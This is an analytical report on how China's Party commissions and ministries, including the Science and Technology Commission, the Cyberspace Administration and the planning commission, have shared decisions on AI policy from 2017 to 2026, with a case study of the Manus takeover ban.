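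The Foreign Affairs Commission has an office whose director normally outranks the foreign minister. The Science and Technology Commission has no comparable layer between itself and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Accounts differ on whether the commission's office is part of the ministry or all of it. Naughton and colleagues, like Goodrich, place the office inside the ministry, which could mean a single department with its own staff. According to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), the entire ministry is the office. China Policy's summary of the reform plan supports MacroPolo, since it assigns the office's work to the restructured ministry rather than to a unit within it. A small unit may still handle the daily paperwork.

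The ministry remains part of the State Council and answers to the premier, but it also serves as the office of a commission headed by another member of the Politburo Standing Committee. This second role is awkward when the ministry is itself a party to a dispute. For example, the Science ministry and the industry ministry might both want to receive the accident reports that AI developers would have to file under the 48-hour clause. If the dispute went to the Science and Technology Commission, the Science ministry would prepare the papers for its own case. The commission's head could still decide against it, but the industry ministry would have good reason to seek another route to the leadership.

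Observers disagree about whether the reform weakened or strengthened the ministry. The South China Morning Post and The Diplomat wrote in 2023 that the commission would take over strategy and policy, and that the ministry would be "relegated" to administrative duties. Trivium China's *Hush, hush, hurry hurry sci-tech come to Xi* (2023) argued instead that a closer link to the Party gave the ministry more authority over other agencies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told Caixin that the "slimming down" of the ministry did not mean that science had become less important to the leadership.

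The word "relegated" exaggerates the change, because the ministry had housed the office of the State Council's leading group since 2018. The reform made that office the commission's instead. The ministry kept much of the planning work, which it now does in the commission's name.

The better evidence dates from 2024 and mostly supports the second view. MacroPolo reports that the commission, acting through the science ministry, got the industry and environment ministries and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to adopt new guidelines for the National Key R&D Projects, a large state research grant programme. The guidelines emphasise the commission's oversight, and the transport ministry was drafting similar ones to keep its projects eligible for central money. According to Goodrich, the commission's office reviews these projects periodically with the Ministry of Finance, and other ministries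 report to it twice a year. It also approved a new laboratory in Xinjiang for research on very deep oil deposits.

The Science ministry could hardly have demanded such reports from its equals with only its old rank. MacroPolo goes further and predicts that other agencies will now treat anything the ministry issues as the will of the Politburo Standing Committee. The guidelines do not establish this, since they invoke the commission and concern research money that the agencies wanted to keep. The agencies might well ignore a letter from the ministry on a subject where it had nothing to offer them.

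The ministry's new authority has other limits. Goodrich found that the planning commission still seemed to approve major scientific facilities. The Asia Society warned that spreading functions across so many agencies could make policy harder to coordinate, although the reform was meant to improve coordination. On balance, the ministry has lost power of its own and gained power from the Party commission that it can use only as long as the commission's head supports it.

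The Diplomat expected the commission to develop like the Cyberspace Administration, which also serves as both a government regulator and the office of a Party commission. That agency gained legal powers through laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and used those powers against large internet companies. The decisions that Goodrich traced to the Science and Technology Commission instead concern research funds, laboratories, regional science centres and large state projects, and none regulates what a private company may sell.

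### Who heads the commission

Early analysts expected Xi to lead the new Central Science and Technology Commission, but they had little evidence because the Party had not named its head or any members. In July 2023, Naughton and colleagues thought he would "probably" chair it, with Ding Xuexiang as a deputy. The Asia Society also assumed Xi would lead it.

The commission's head became publicly known on 25 June 2024, when Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* (2024), a report on a speech to scientists, called Ding the "director of China's central science and technology commission". The government's website carried the text. Ding heads the whole commission, but the title "director" can mislead because in the Foreign Affairs Commission, Wang Yi is director of the office and Xi heads the commission. According to Goodrich, the science minister is thought to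 be the director of the Science and Technology Commission's office. Yin Hejun was still science minister, and led the ministry's Party group, at the end of October 2026.

Xinhua used Ding's commission title again in January 2025, in *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancements* (2025), and on 26 January 2026, in *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). It omitted the title from its coverage of Ding's speech to the science academies in July 2026, and again in October, in *Chinese vice premier meets foreign representatives attending International Science Council meeting* (2026).

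The July and October reports probably omit Ding's commission title because of the type of event they cover. All three reports that use the title are about national science and technology conferences, while the July report is about an assembly of academy members and the October report is about a meeting with foreigners. Ding was clearly still handling science policy at both events. It is reasonable to treat him as head of the commission at the end of 2026, but the last official confirmation is from January.

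Ding's background suits the job, as he worked for many years at a materials research institute in Shanghai and later served as Xi's chief of staff. In the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the appointment as "delegated centralisation", in which Xi keeps his political authority but leaves more policymaking to trusted aides.

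The rank of the person in charge has not risen. Li Keqiang, the formal head of the old leading group, sat on the Standing Committee, and as premier he outranked any vice premier. Ding's advantages are that he is close to Xi and leads a Party body. Xie Maosong of Tsinghua University saw the choice of Ding as a sign of stronger political will, but he was comparing Ding with Liu He, who had handled technology before and never sat on the Standing Committee.

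Naughton and colleagues expected the ministry to become more important because Xi would probably chair the commission whose office it ran. Ding heads the commission instead. This gives the ministry a powerful patron, but a minister who loses an argument in the commission can still hope that Xi will take a different view.

The other members are mostly unknown. Naughton and colleagues expected the main economic ministries, the two national academies and the armed forces to have seats. By September 2024 some ministries had disclosed that they were members, including the Ministry of Natural Resources. Goodrich also found signs of an inner group of standing members, which would let the commission do some of its work with only a few people present.

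### When it has met

Press reports date the commission's first meeting to the spring, July or August of 2023. August is when the news came out. The meeting had taken place by 17 July, when the Science ministry wrote on its website that its officials were studying the outcome of the "first meeting". Zheng reported in *China's new Communist Party body to drive tech self-reliance* that almost nobody noticed the post until state media drew attention to it in August.

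The Diplomat dates the commission's first meeting to 10 July 2023. According to the South China Morning Post, the ministry held a study session about the meeting that day, and the meeting's own date and place were not public. The second account is more convincing because it distinguishes between the two events and explains how someone could have confused them. The commission therefore first met on or before 10 July. Trivium China thought it had met in the spring, which is possible, though Naughton and colleagues had seen no public activity by mid-June.

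The commission had met at least three times by January 2024, about six months after its first meeting, according to a Beijing city government report that Goodrich cites. The report does not give exact dates. From this and other local reports, Goodrich infers that the commission met about once a quarter.

| Meeting | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First | Between March and 10 July 2023 | Science ministry's study session and website post |
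| Second and third | By January 2024 | Beijing city government, cited by Goodrich |

The documented list of meetings stops there, and no later meeting appears in Goodrich's article of September 2024, MacroPolo's of December 2024 or Xinhua's report on Ding's speech in January 2026. If the commission kept meeting quarterly, it would have met about a dozen times by the end of 2026, but this is only an extrapolation. The earlier meetings came to light through a ministry's website and a city's report, so similar sources may well record others.

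The commission's decisions are easier to trace than its meetings. In November 2023, according to a news outlet in Xi'an, the commission issued a plan designating Beijing, Shanghai and the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong as international centres of innovation, and Xi'an as one of several regional centres. The commission also approved the Finance Ministry's rules on central funds for local science, and a national project on deep mining. In each case, a ministry, agency or local government disclosed the commission's role to show high-level backing.

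### The ministry's role in AI

None of the published summaries of the reform treats AI as a separate function, so the ministry's role in AI has to be inferred from the general division of labour. That role differs between research, ethics and foreign contacts.

The science ministry still plans research but is less involved in individual grants. The largest agency it gave up managed most of the main projects in the National Key R&D Program, along with other high-technology research. Applications for AI projects in that program would now go to the Natural Science Foundation. The commission decides which national projects matter most, and a 2021 development plan had already listed AI as a strategic field. The industry ministry is responsible for turning research into industry, and it also took over the zones where many technology companies have their offices.

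Some Chinese experts wanted the state to leave commercial AI alone. Yang Hongshan of Renmin University, whom Naughton and colleagues quote, argued in 2023 that companies were already very active in AI applications and that policy should protect their drive. Under this approach, the commission would concentrate on the research and hardware that companies could not provide, and would have little reason to discuss chatbots.

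The ministry still presents AI research policy to the public. In October 2025 Yin presented the science plans for 2026–30 at a Party news conference, where topics included stronger development of AI, according to China Daily's *Highlights of news conference on CPC plenary session* (2025). Very little is publicly known about what the commission itself has done on AI. Goodrich found "almost no public reference" to the commission in connection with AI or semiconductors, but suspected that it was active in private.

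The reform moved the national ethics committee under the commission. The Science ministry, as the commission's office, presumably handles the committee's papers, which puts it in a good position to help draft rules for AI research. Ethics has become more prominent since. In July 2026 Xi called for stronger ethics and safety governance in science. 新华社's *学习贯彻习近平总书记“科技三会”重要讲话系列学习快评* (2026), a set of commentaries from the state news agency, named AI as a technology with growing benefits and dangers. It called for better risk assessment, early warning and emergency response, and for a larger Chinese role in global governance of science. A rule on reporting AI accidents would fit these aims, though the Cyberspace Administration is responsible for services already on the market.

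The Ministry of Science and Technology appears to have kept international cooperation, except for the recruitment of foreign experts. Its *China-Tajikistan Joint Committee on Science and Technology Cooperation Holds Third Meeting* (2023) describes a July 2023 meeting at which a vice minister led the Chinese side. *Minister Wang Zhigang Meets Cambodian Minister Delegate Attached to the Prime Minister* (2023), also from the ministry, records that Wang, then the minister, discussed a cooperation agreement with a Cambodian official that month. Both meetings are weak evidence of the final arrangement because they fell in the middle of the reorganisation. The accounts of the transfers are stronger evidence, since none mentions intergovernmental cooperation among the functions that left the ministry.

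Foreign negotiators may find that a science official is better connected than before 2023 but has a narrower remit. The official's ministry can put a question to Ding through the commission it serves, without first persuading every other department. Its experts could advise Ding on what counts as a serious laboratory accident under the 48-hour clause, but they could not promise that the industry ministry would make companies report one, or that the Cyberspace Administration would share what it learned from online services.

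The commission is not responsible for diplomacy either, and the science minister probably has no seat on the Foreign Affairs Commission. If the Science Ministry wanted China to accept the clause, it would have to win over the Foreign Ministry and Wang Yi's office, or persuade Ding to raise the matter with Xi.

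## Which bodies made China's main decisions on AI?

The commissions have formal powers over most of AI policy, but this does not show that they used them. Six decisions between 2017 and 2026 can help test whether they did, because each left some public evidence of who drafted it, who issued it and whether a Party body took part. A government body or a leader speaking for the state announced all six. Press reports link only one, the order to undo Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus, to a particular central commission, and those reports rely on anonymous sources.

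### The 2017 plan and the Science ministry

On 20 July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Wang Zhigang, a vice minister of science and technology, explained the plan to the public in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) lists the science ministry as the lead on the document. The ministry was therefore probably the main drafter, though other departments would have contributed.

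The plan's last chapter says the work follows the "unified deployment of the Party Center and the State Council" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). That wording does not show whether the Politburo, its Standing Committee or only a few leaders had approved the plan. Under the plan, a leading small group on reform of the science system would coordinate the work, deliberate on major policies and supervise the departments. An office inside the Science ministry would handle implementation, with advice from a committee of experts.

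In the first months, according to Triolo and Goodrich, Xi delegated oversight to Liu Yandong, the Politburo member responsible for science and technology, who had little technical background and relied on the science agencies for detailed policy. Fifteen other agencies joined the Science ministry's implementation office, and three organisations from the armed forces had seats there. The expert committee had 27 members, mostly senior academics, along with executives from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two smaller AI companies.

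The Science ministry got the lead because it had run earlier research programmes and controlled most of the central government's research money. But Triolo and Goodrich called its lead "nominal" and considered the National Development and Reform Commission equally influential. That commission is a State Council body for economic planning, not a Party commission. It could subsidise companies quickly and had a say in foreign investment. Triolo and Goodrich expected the Cyberspace Administration to play a smaller role, which they thought would centre on law, standards and data.

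The leading small group that coordinated the 2017 plan was one of the four that the Science and Technology Commission replaced in 2023. The commission presumably inherited oversight of the plan, but no published document confirms this.

### The Cyberspace Administration and the 2023 rules

The Cyberspace Administration is both the internet regulator and the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and it chooses its name to suit the document. It used its government name for the 2023 rules on generative AI and its Party name for the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued with seven other bodies. This is probably because companies have to obey the 2023 rules, which therefore need the authority of the state, while the manufacturing policy mainly directs other officials.

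The 2023 rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, cover chatbots, image generators and similar services. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft for public comment in April 2023. The final version appeared in July and took effect on 15 August. Its opening notice is unusually clear about who approved the measures. The agency's own leadership passed them at a meeting on 23 May, and six other departments agreed to them: the planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The notice does not mention the Cyberspace Affairs Commission or any other Party body.

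The final version was milder than the draft. For example, it exempted companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China. Between the two versions, on 28 April, the Politburo met to discuss the economy and, according to the official summary, called for attention both to developing "artificial general intelligence" and to preventing its risks. The regulator may have taken this as a signal to relax the rules. But companies had also objected to the draft, and the departments responsible for industry and research had their own reasons to want changes. The timing alone does not show which of these mattered most.

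The Party's part is especially hard to identify in this case. If the agency's director took the draft to the head of the Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the same staff would have prepared the papers for both bodies, and outsiders would have seen nothing. The agreement of the six departments shows more clearly that the Cyberspace Administration, despite its Party rank, did not regulate generative AI alone. Under the measures, each department supervises the technology within its own field.

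### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in a speech to foreign leaders at the Belt and Road Forum. The Cyberspace Administration and the Foreign Ministry published the text, in which China calls for AI that is safe, under human control and open to all countries.

A Xinhua retrospective that Science and Technology Daily carried in July 2026 credits the initiative to Xi's leadership. Official media credit Xi with most major policies, so this is weak evidence of who wrote the initiative. The two agencies that published the text are the most likely drafters. The Foreign Affairs Commission's remit includes statements of China's position towards the whole world, so the commission or its office very probably cleared the text before Xi spoke, but neither has published anything about it.

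No other country had to sign the initiative, and it created no legal duty. Its main practical effect inside China was to give officials a text they could safely repeat. In April 2026, Ding Xuexiang was still calling for its "sound implementation", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026).

### From a Politburo study session to "AI Plus"

The Politburo discussed AI at a study session on 25 April 2025. These sessions are held for leading experts to lecture the members on a subject, not to approve policy. Yiyi Lu, a scholar quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), wrote in 2007 that the sessions also send signals to lower officials and build consensus.

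At the April session, Xi called for better Chinese chips and software, wider use of AI in research, new AI laws and a system for monitoring risks, according to the summary in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Politburo had held only one earlier session on AI, in 2018. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the fullest public account of each session is a Xinhua report, so outsiders know what Xi wanted to publicise but little about what the other members said.

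The choice of lecturers is a small clue about who has access to the Politburo. Gao Wen spoke in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025, and both had been on the expert committee that the Science ministry set up for the 2017 plan. The ministry's advisers evidently have some access, although both men were eminent enough to be obvious choices without that connection.

Four months after the Politburo session, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI in almost every part of the economy. The government had announced the initiative in its 2024 work report, according to Trivium China's *State Council approves “AI Plus” initiative to boost industry adoption* (2025). In the 2025 work report, which SESEC's *China Approves “AI +” Action Plan to Drive Industrial Integration* (2025) quotes, the government had also promised to continue it. The premier, Li Qiang, chaired the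 State Council meeting that approved the policy on 31 July 2025. At most, the Politburo session added political weight and some priorities to a programme the government had already begun.

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. More than 70 per cent of the relevant users should have smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The policy also calls for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, much as Xi had in April.

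The policy's closing part tells officials to uphold the Party's leadership and gives overall coordination to the planning commission. It names no central commission and gives no special role to the Science ministry, even though scientific research comes first among the six fields. Three days after the policy came out, the planning commission held a press conference on how it would respond, which SESEC (2025) summarised. This makes the planning commission the most likely drafter, but the text carries only the State Council's name.

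The planning commission has since taken on more AI policy, including some international policy. In July 2026, it and other departments issued an action plan on international cooperation in AI. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan covers eight areas, including the supply of data, access to computing power and open-source development. The planning commission can direct money and projects in these three areas at home, so a foreign ministry that promised them to other countries would depend on the commission to deliver them.

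### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in a speech by Li Qiang at a conference in Shanghai. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) dates the proposal to 26 July 2025. Li also warned that AI could become a monopoly and urged developing countries to help write the rules, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

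Xi took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. By the following June, China was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), which drew on official sources.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Wang Yi signed "on behalf of the Chinese government", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and global governance on AI. The Foreign Ministry also handled the next signings, on 31 July, when an assistant foreign minister watched representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sign. Fudan University (2026) also lists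 Georgia and Tanzania as signing that day.

Only the government acted publicly in this decision. The premier proposed the organisation and the foreign minister signed the agreement. Nobody has disclosed who drafted it, though the Foreign Ministry most likely did. A premier would hardly propose a new international organisation in China's largest city without the agreement of the Politburo Standing Committee, so the leadership had probably decided to create it before July 2025. Neither the Standing Committee nor the Foreign Affairs Commission has published such a decision.

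The day after the signing, Xi opened the 2026 edition of the same conference with a speech on building a just and equitable system of global AI governance. He called the new organisation a milestone in the history of AI. The speech's four themes were open innovation, safety, respect for different civilisations and better global governance. According to Science and Technology Daily, Xi asked how people should live with machines that begin to think and how to ensure safety once algorithms take part in decisions. He argued that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it.

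Xi also made specific promises, which China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) presented as help for developing countries. China will offer them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Science and Technology Daily reported that China will also build AI application centres for six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and bring its weather-warning system, Mazu, into use in 30 countries.

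Several agencies will have to carry out these promises, so officials must have agreed on the numbers, and at least roughly on the cost, before Xi spoke. The passage on losing control, by contrast, does not commit China to warning anyone, though an official who wanted China to accept the 48-hour accident warning could quote it in support.

### The Manus takeover

Manus, which makes an AI agent, began as a Chinese start-up. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. The agencies involved are better documented for this acquisition than for any of the five policies.

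China's commerce ministry responded first. In January 2026 it announced a review of whether the Manus deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and investment abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026). In March the planning commission summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

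On 27 April the planning commission published a single sentence prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw from it. According to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), the Office of the Working Mechanism for Security Review of Foreign Investment formally made the decision. The office is in the planning commission, which leads the mechanism with the commerce ministry. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), the lawyer Zhou thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

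The National Security Commission, which Xi heads, may have reached a view before the planning commission did. The Financial Times reported that the security commission had assessed the deal soon after Meta announced it. OODA Loop's summary of that report, *Inside China's probe of Meta's 'conspiratorial' $2bn Manus deal*, says the security commission called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial" and bars founders* says this assessment triggered the review by several agencies.

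If the report is right, the case closely matches the theory of how commissions work, because a Party commission judged the political danger and a government body with legal powers turned that judgment into an order. But the evidence comes from two people who learned of the assessment later, and neither summary mentions an instruction to block the deal. The agencies spent about four months considering different legal tools, perhaps because the outcome was still open, or because they knew the outcome and needed a legal basis for it. Some officials reportedly worried that harsh measures would frighten the technology industry, which suggests that the matter was not fully settled.

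Diplomacy may also have played a part. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was partly meant to build leverage before a summit between Xi and US President Donald Trump, according to *China blocks Meta’s $2bn purchase of AI group Manus* (The Irish Times, 2026). The same person thought a completed deal would be hard to unwind and saw the order mainly as a warning to others.

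The case also shows that the planning commission now works on more than economic plans. Miami Herald's *Facebook Fight Shows Beijing Determined To Keep Chinese AI Out Of US*, a Newsweek article, reports that the commission has taken on more national security questions in recent years, including a Hong Kong conglomerate's sale of ports near the Panama Canal.

### The six decisions compared

| Decision | Who drafted it | Who issued it | Party body on record | Inferred only |
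|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | Unnamed; the Science ministry had the lead | State Council | "Party Centre", in general terms | Approval by the Politburo or its Standing Committee |
| Generative AI rules, July 2023 | Cyberspace Administration | Cyberspace Administration and six departments | None | Guidance from the Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Unknown | Xi announced it; the Cyberspace Administration and Foreign Ministry published it | None, apart from Xi's own role | Drafting by those two agencies; clearance by the Foreign Affairs Commission |
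| "AI Plus", August 2025 | Unnamed | State Council | None for the text; the Politburo had studied AI in April | Drafting by the planning commission; approval by the Standing Committee |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2025 to July 2026 | Unknown | Li Qiang proposed it; Wang Yi signed for the government | None | Drafting by the Foreign Ministry; approval by the Foreign Affairs Commission and Standing Committee |
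| Ban on the Manus takeover, April 2026 | Planning commission's review office, probably with the commerce ministry | The same office | National Security Commission, according to anonymous sources | That its assessment decided the outcome |

Party bodies may have been involved where the entries are empty, but those entries do not support any claim to know that a particular commission approved a particular policy. The table shows more about the government side, where the lead has moved from one body to another. The Science ministry led in 2017. By 2023 the most urgent concern was chatbots' answers to the public, and the Cyberspace Administration wrote the rules. In 2025 the priority was to spread AI through the economy, and the planning commission took over coordination. The Science ministry was not among the eight bodies that issued the policy on AI in manufacturing.

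### Where the Science and Technology Commission appears

The Science and Technology Commission does not appear in the public record of any of the six decisions. Two of the decisions came before the commission existed or in its first months, and the Manus case was about security, so its absence from those cases means little. Its absence from "AI Plus" is more surprising, because that policy covers basic research, AI chips and the training of scientists.

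By contrast, the commission's head, Ding, often speaks about AI. At a conference on digital development in April 2026, he demanded that China's AI industry be self-reliant enough to withstand outside pressure, serve practical applications, coordinate more closely along its supply chain, and cooperate with other countries on computing power, data and talent. He also demanded that AI stay safe and under human control. In October he invited the members of Tsinghua's advisory board to support the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua.

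These subjects go well beyond what Ding had raised in July, when he urged the national academies to use AI in research. Xinhua left out his commission title in April too, so none of these appearances shows the commission itself acting. But they show that Ding, one of China's seven most senior leaders, deals with AI research, industry, safety and diplomacy together, which may matter more in practice than the commission's formal remit.

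The science minister, Yin Hejun, has also hinted at more central direction. Li (2025), in *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies*, reported that Yin promised better "top-level design" for AI in 2026–30. Party commissions do this kind of work, and Yin's ministry serves as the office of one. But Yin spoke as a minister and did not say which body would do it.

There is no public sign of a new central commission or ministry for AI in 2025 or 2026. The State Council assigned "AI Plus" to an existing body. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in early 2025, is a network of research institutions with no power to regulate. A leading small group on AI could still exist unannounced, since the Party took 15 months to reveal who headed the Science and Technology Commission.

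### Five channels and an agreement that crosses them

The decisions suggest a rough division of labour. The pairings in the next table are based partly on the six cases and partly on the commissions' formal remits.

| Kind of AI decision | Leading government body | Party body with the clearest claim | Best example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Science ministry | Science and Technology Commission | 2017 plan |
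| Content and online services | Cyberspace Administration | Cyberspace Affairs Commission | 2023 rules |
| Industry | Planning commission, with the industry ministry | Unclear; possibly the commission on finance and economics | "AI Plus" |
| Security | Ministry of State Security; planning commission for foreign takeovers | National Security Commission | Manus |
| Diplomacy | Foreign Ministry | Foreign Affairs Commission | World AI Cooperation Organization |

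The 48-hour warning would involve all five bodies. If a public chatbot caused the accident, the Cyberspace Administration would expect to receive the report. An accident in a research laboratory would concern the science ministry, and one in a factory would concern the industry ministry. The security ministry would want to check what a warning might reveal about Chinese systems to a foreign government. The Foreign Ministry would still have to negotiate the clause.

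Nobody below the top leadership has authority over all of these bodies. The planning commission coordinates "AI Plus", but it belongs to the State Council and cannot give orders to a Party office. The commissions involved have three different heads, so a serious disagreement among them would have to go to the Standing Committee or to Xi personally.

That need not take long. The premier launched the idea of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and China proposed and signed the agreement on it within a year. A commission under Xi reportedly raised the alarm about Manus, and several agencies dealt with the case in four months. In both cases, the ministries knew from the start that their leaders wanted a result. A clause that a foreign delegation proposes to a mid-level official has no such support, and any one of the five channels could delay it.

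A narrower clause, covering only AI services already open to the public, would have a better chance because the Cyberspace Administration could collect the reports under its existing powers and the Science ministry would have little reason to object. But it would leave out accidents inside laboratories, which may be the ones a foreign government most wants to hear about.

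## Do the commissions decide, or approve what others have settled?

The public record of China's AI decisions fits several explanations of who made them. When a ministry publishes a rule and no commission claims it, a commission may still have written the important parts. It may also have passed on an order from Xi, approved a text that the ministries had already agreed on, or never seen the rule at all. Specialists on Chinese politics were arguing about these possibilities long before AI, mostly with evidence from fields such as energy, health and trade. They give four main accounts:

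- The commissions make policy themselves.
- Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee decide, and the commissions carry their will to the ministries.
- Ministries and experts bargain out the content, and the commissions settle only what remains in dispute.
- The balance varies with the issue and with how much the leaders care about it.

Few writers hold only one of these views, and the same study often contains evidence for two or three.

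### Fragmented authoritarianism

The argument goes back to fragmented authoritarianism, the idea that China was still authoritarian but power below the top was divided. Kenneth Lieberthal set it out in the introduction to a 1992 book on Chinese bureaucracy that he edited with David Lampton. As Tsai (2026) summarises it in *Integrated fragmentation and the role of leading small groups in Chinese politics*, market reforms had created competing interests inside the state. Parts of the bureaucracy and local governments began to bargain with the central leadership over its policies, which made it harder for the leadership to get what it wanted.

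Lieberthal and Lampton described the bargaining as a negotiation over resources between units that "effectively have mutual veto power". Yu and Ridout (2021), in *Who decides China's foreign policy?*, still apply that description to ministries that share responsibility for carbon emissions and renewable energy. Even without a formal veto, such a ministry can delay a policy that depends on its staff, data or money by being slow to provide them.

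Andrew Mertha later extended the model to non-governmental organisations that try to influence policy, calling this "fragmented authoritarianism 2.0". Lieberthal mentioned the model's limitations in the title of his own chapter. The leadership gets several ministries to act together partly through the leading small groups.

### Commissions that make policy

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that under Xi the Party had moved decision-making functions from government bodies to leading small groups and commissions.

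Tsai's study explains how such a body could impose a decision on ministries that do not want it. Tsai uses Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard's term "integrated fragmentation" to describe a system in which ministries keep their separate interests but a group above them limits how far they can bargain. Tsai regards the commissions as leading small groups under another name.

Tsai acknowledges that outsiders know too little about any single group to write a case study of it. The study instead combines fragments about many groups from official documents, Chinese press reports, a former vice premier's book, a confidential interview and one television broadcast. From these, Tsai identifies three people who hold a group together: its leader, the head of its most important department (the "lead department") and the director of its office.

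The leader's main power is over careers. In 2009 the Party's personnel department chose an official for promotion, but a retired leader objected that the official had ignored orders and missed meetings of a leading small group, which delayed the promotion by a year. In 2013 a group on energy saving in Guangxi, in southern China, warned members that those who failed to improve would lose their posts and be barred from promotion for two years.

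High rank does not guarantee that a leader will be obeyed. Tsai concludes that the leader's personal prestige matters most. Premier Wen Jiabao led the disaster relief group after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, but some of its generals were reportedly reluctant to follow his orders. Wu Yi, a vice premier, ran a group on product quality and food safety very effectively for eight months, but it practically stopped working after she retired in March 2008. Zhu Rongji was also only a vice premier in 1991, when he ordered local governments to clear up chains of unpaid debt between companies by a deadline or explain the failure to him directly.

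The lead department has a less visible power, because it drafts the papers that determine what a meeting discusses. The Party keeps the ranking of departments inside each group secret, but in June 2014 state television showed the group on finance and economics in session, and Tsai worked out the ranking from the seating. The head of the planning commission sat twelfth. The eleven people ahead of him were seated by their personal rank as state leaders, so Tsai places the planning commission first among the departments, with the Foreign Ministry second and the Science Ministry fourth.

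The office director drafts the leader's reports, presses departments that fall behind and can privately tell the leader how each department head is performing. The Science ministry serves as the Science and Technology Commission's office and is probably its lead department too. If Tsai is right about what these roles involve, a decision by the commission could be largely the ministry's own work, backed by a higher authority.

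Tsai's most striking evidence that commissions make policy is a count of documents. The Party's commission on reform reviewed 15 documents at its first meeting, on 28 March 2018, while the Politburo reviewed one at its meeting the following month. Tsai infers that the reform commission now matters more than the Politburo in making policy. The comparison covers only one meeting of each body, and the reform commission had just been upgraded from a leading small group, so it may have had a backlog. A single Politburo document can also matter more than 15 others. The most important limitation is that the count does not show whether the commission changed anything in the documents.

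The reform commission is unusually open about its work, but its public record is incomplete. Trivium China (2025) found that the commission had held more meetings than the 27 it publicly acknowledged, and thought the unacknowledged ones probably dealt with sensitive matters such as economic security. It also found that the commission was meeting much less often in Xi's third term than in his second. A commission that meets rarely can still make large decisions, but it has to leave more of the detail to others.

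### Xi and the Standing Committee

Tsai also makes the best argument that the commissions are Xi's personal instruments. A General Secretary has to deal with six colleagues in the Standing Committee, but only two or three of them sit as deputies in a commission that Xi heads, and people he trusts hold the other key posts. Xi therefore gains power whenever business moves from the Standing Committee to a commission. Tsai calls these commissions "mini-Politburos" and doubts that the most powerful of them will outlast Xi.

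*Burying Deng* (Czin 2025) reports that in Xi's first years in office, a new leading group on reform took over some of the responsibilities of the State Council, then led by Premier Li Keqiang. Czin also describes how Xi changed the Party's calendar to suit himself. At the end of 2023, Xi postponed a major Central Committee meeting, usually devoted to the economy, and held a foreign affairs conference instead. It was his third such conference, as many as all his predecessors combined had held.

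Xi's control over appointments gives officials a strong reason to comply. Guoguang Wu (2025), in *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, reports that Xi led the group that assessed candidates for the 2022 Central Committee, which met 13 times and approved the work of 45 investigation teams. Even after this vetting, the Party had purged 30 of the 376 full and alternate members by October 2025. Few ministers facing that risk would argue with a view Xi had already expressed. There may also be a structural reason for one-man leadership. The Jamestown Foundation, drawing on the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith, notes that Leninist parties are organised around tasks and so benefit from having one person set them.

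Official reports encourage this view. According to Xinhua's *Xi plays decisive role in drafting CPC leadership's resolution* (2026), Xi headed the group that drafted the Central Committee's resolution on Party discipline in October 2026 and guided its work throughout. State media routinely praise Xi's leadership, but heading a drafting group is a specific job. Still, Party discipline is a subject Xi cares about deeply, so his role in that resolution is weak evidence about how technical questions in AI are decided.

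If Xi uses commissions to avoid bargaining with the Standing Committee, then the Standing Committee has lost power to him along with everyone else, and it is misleading to say that he and the Standing Committee decide together.

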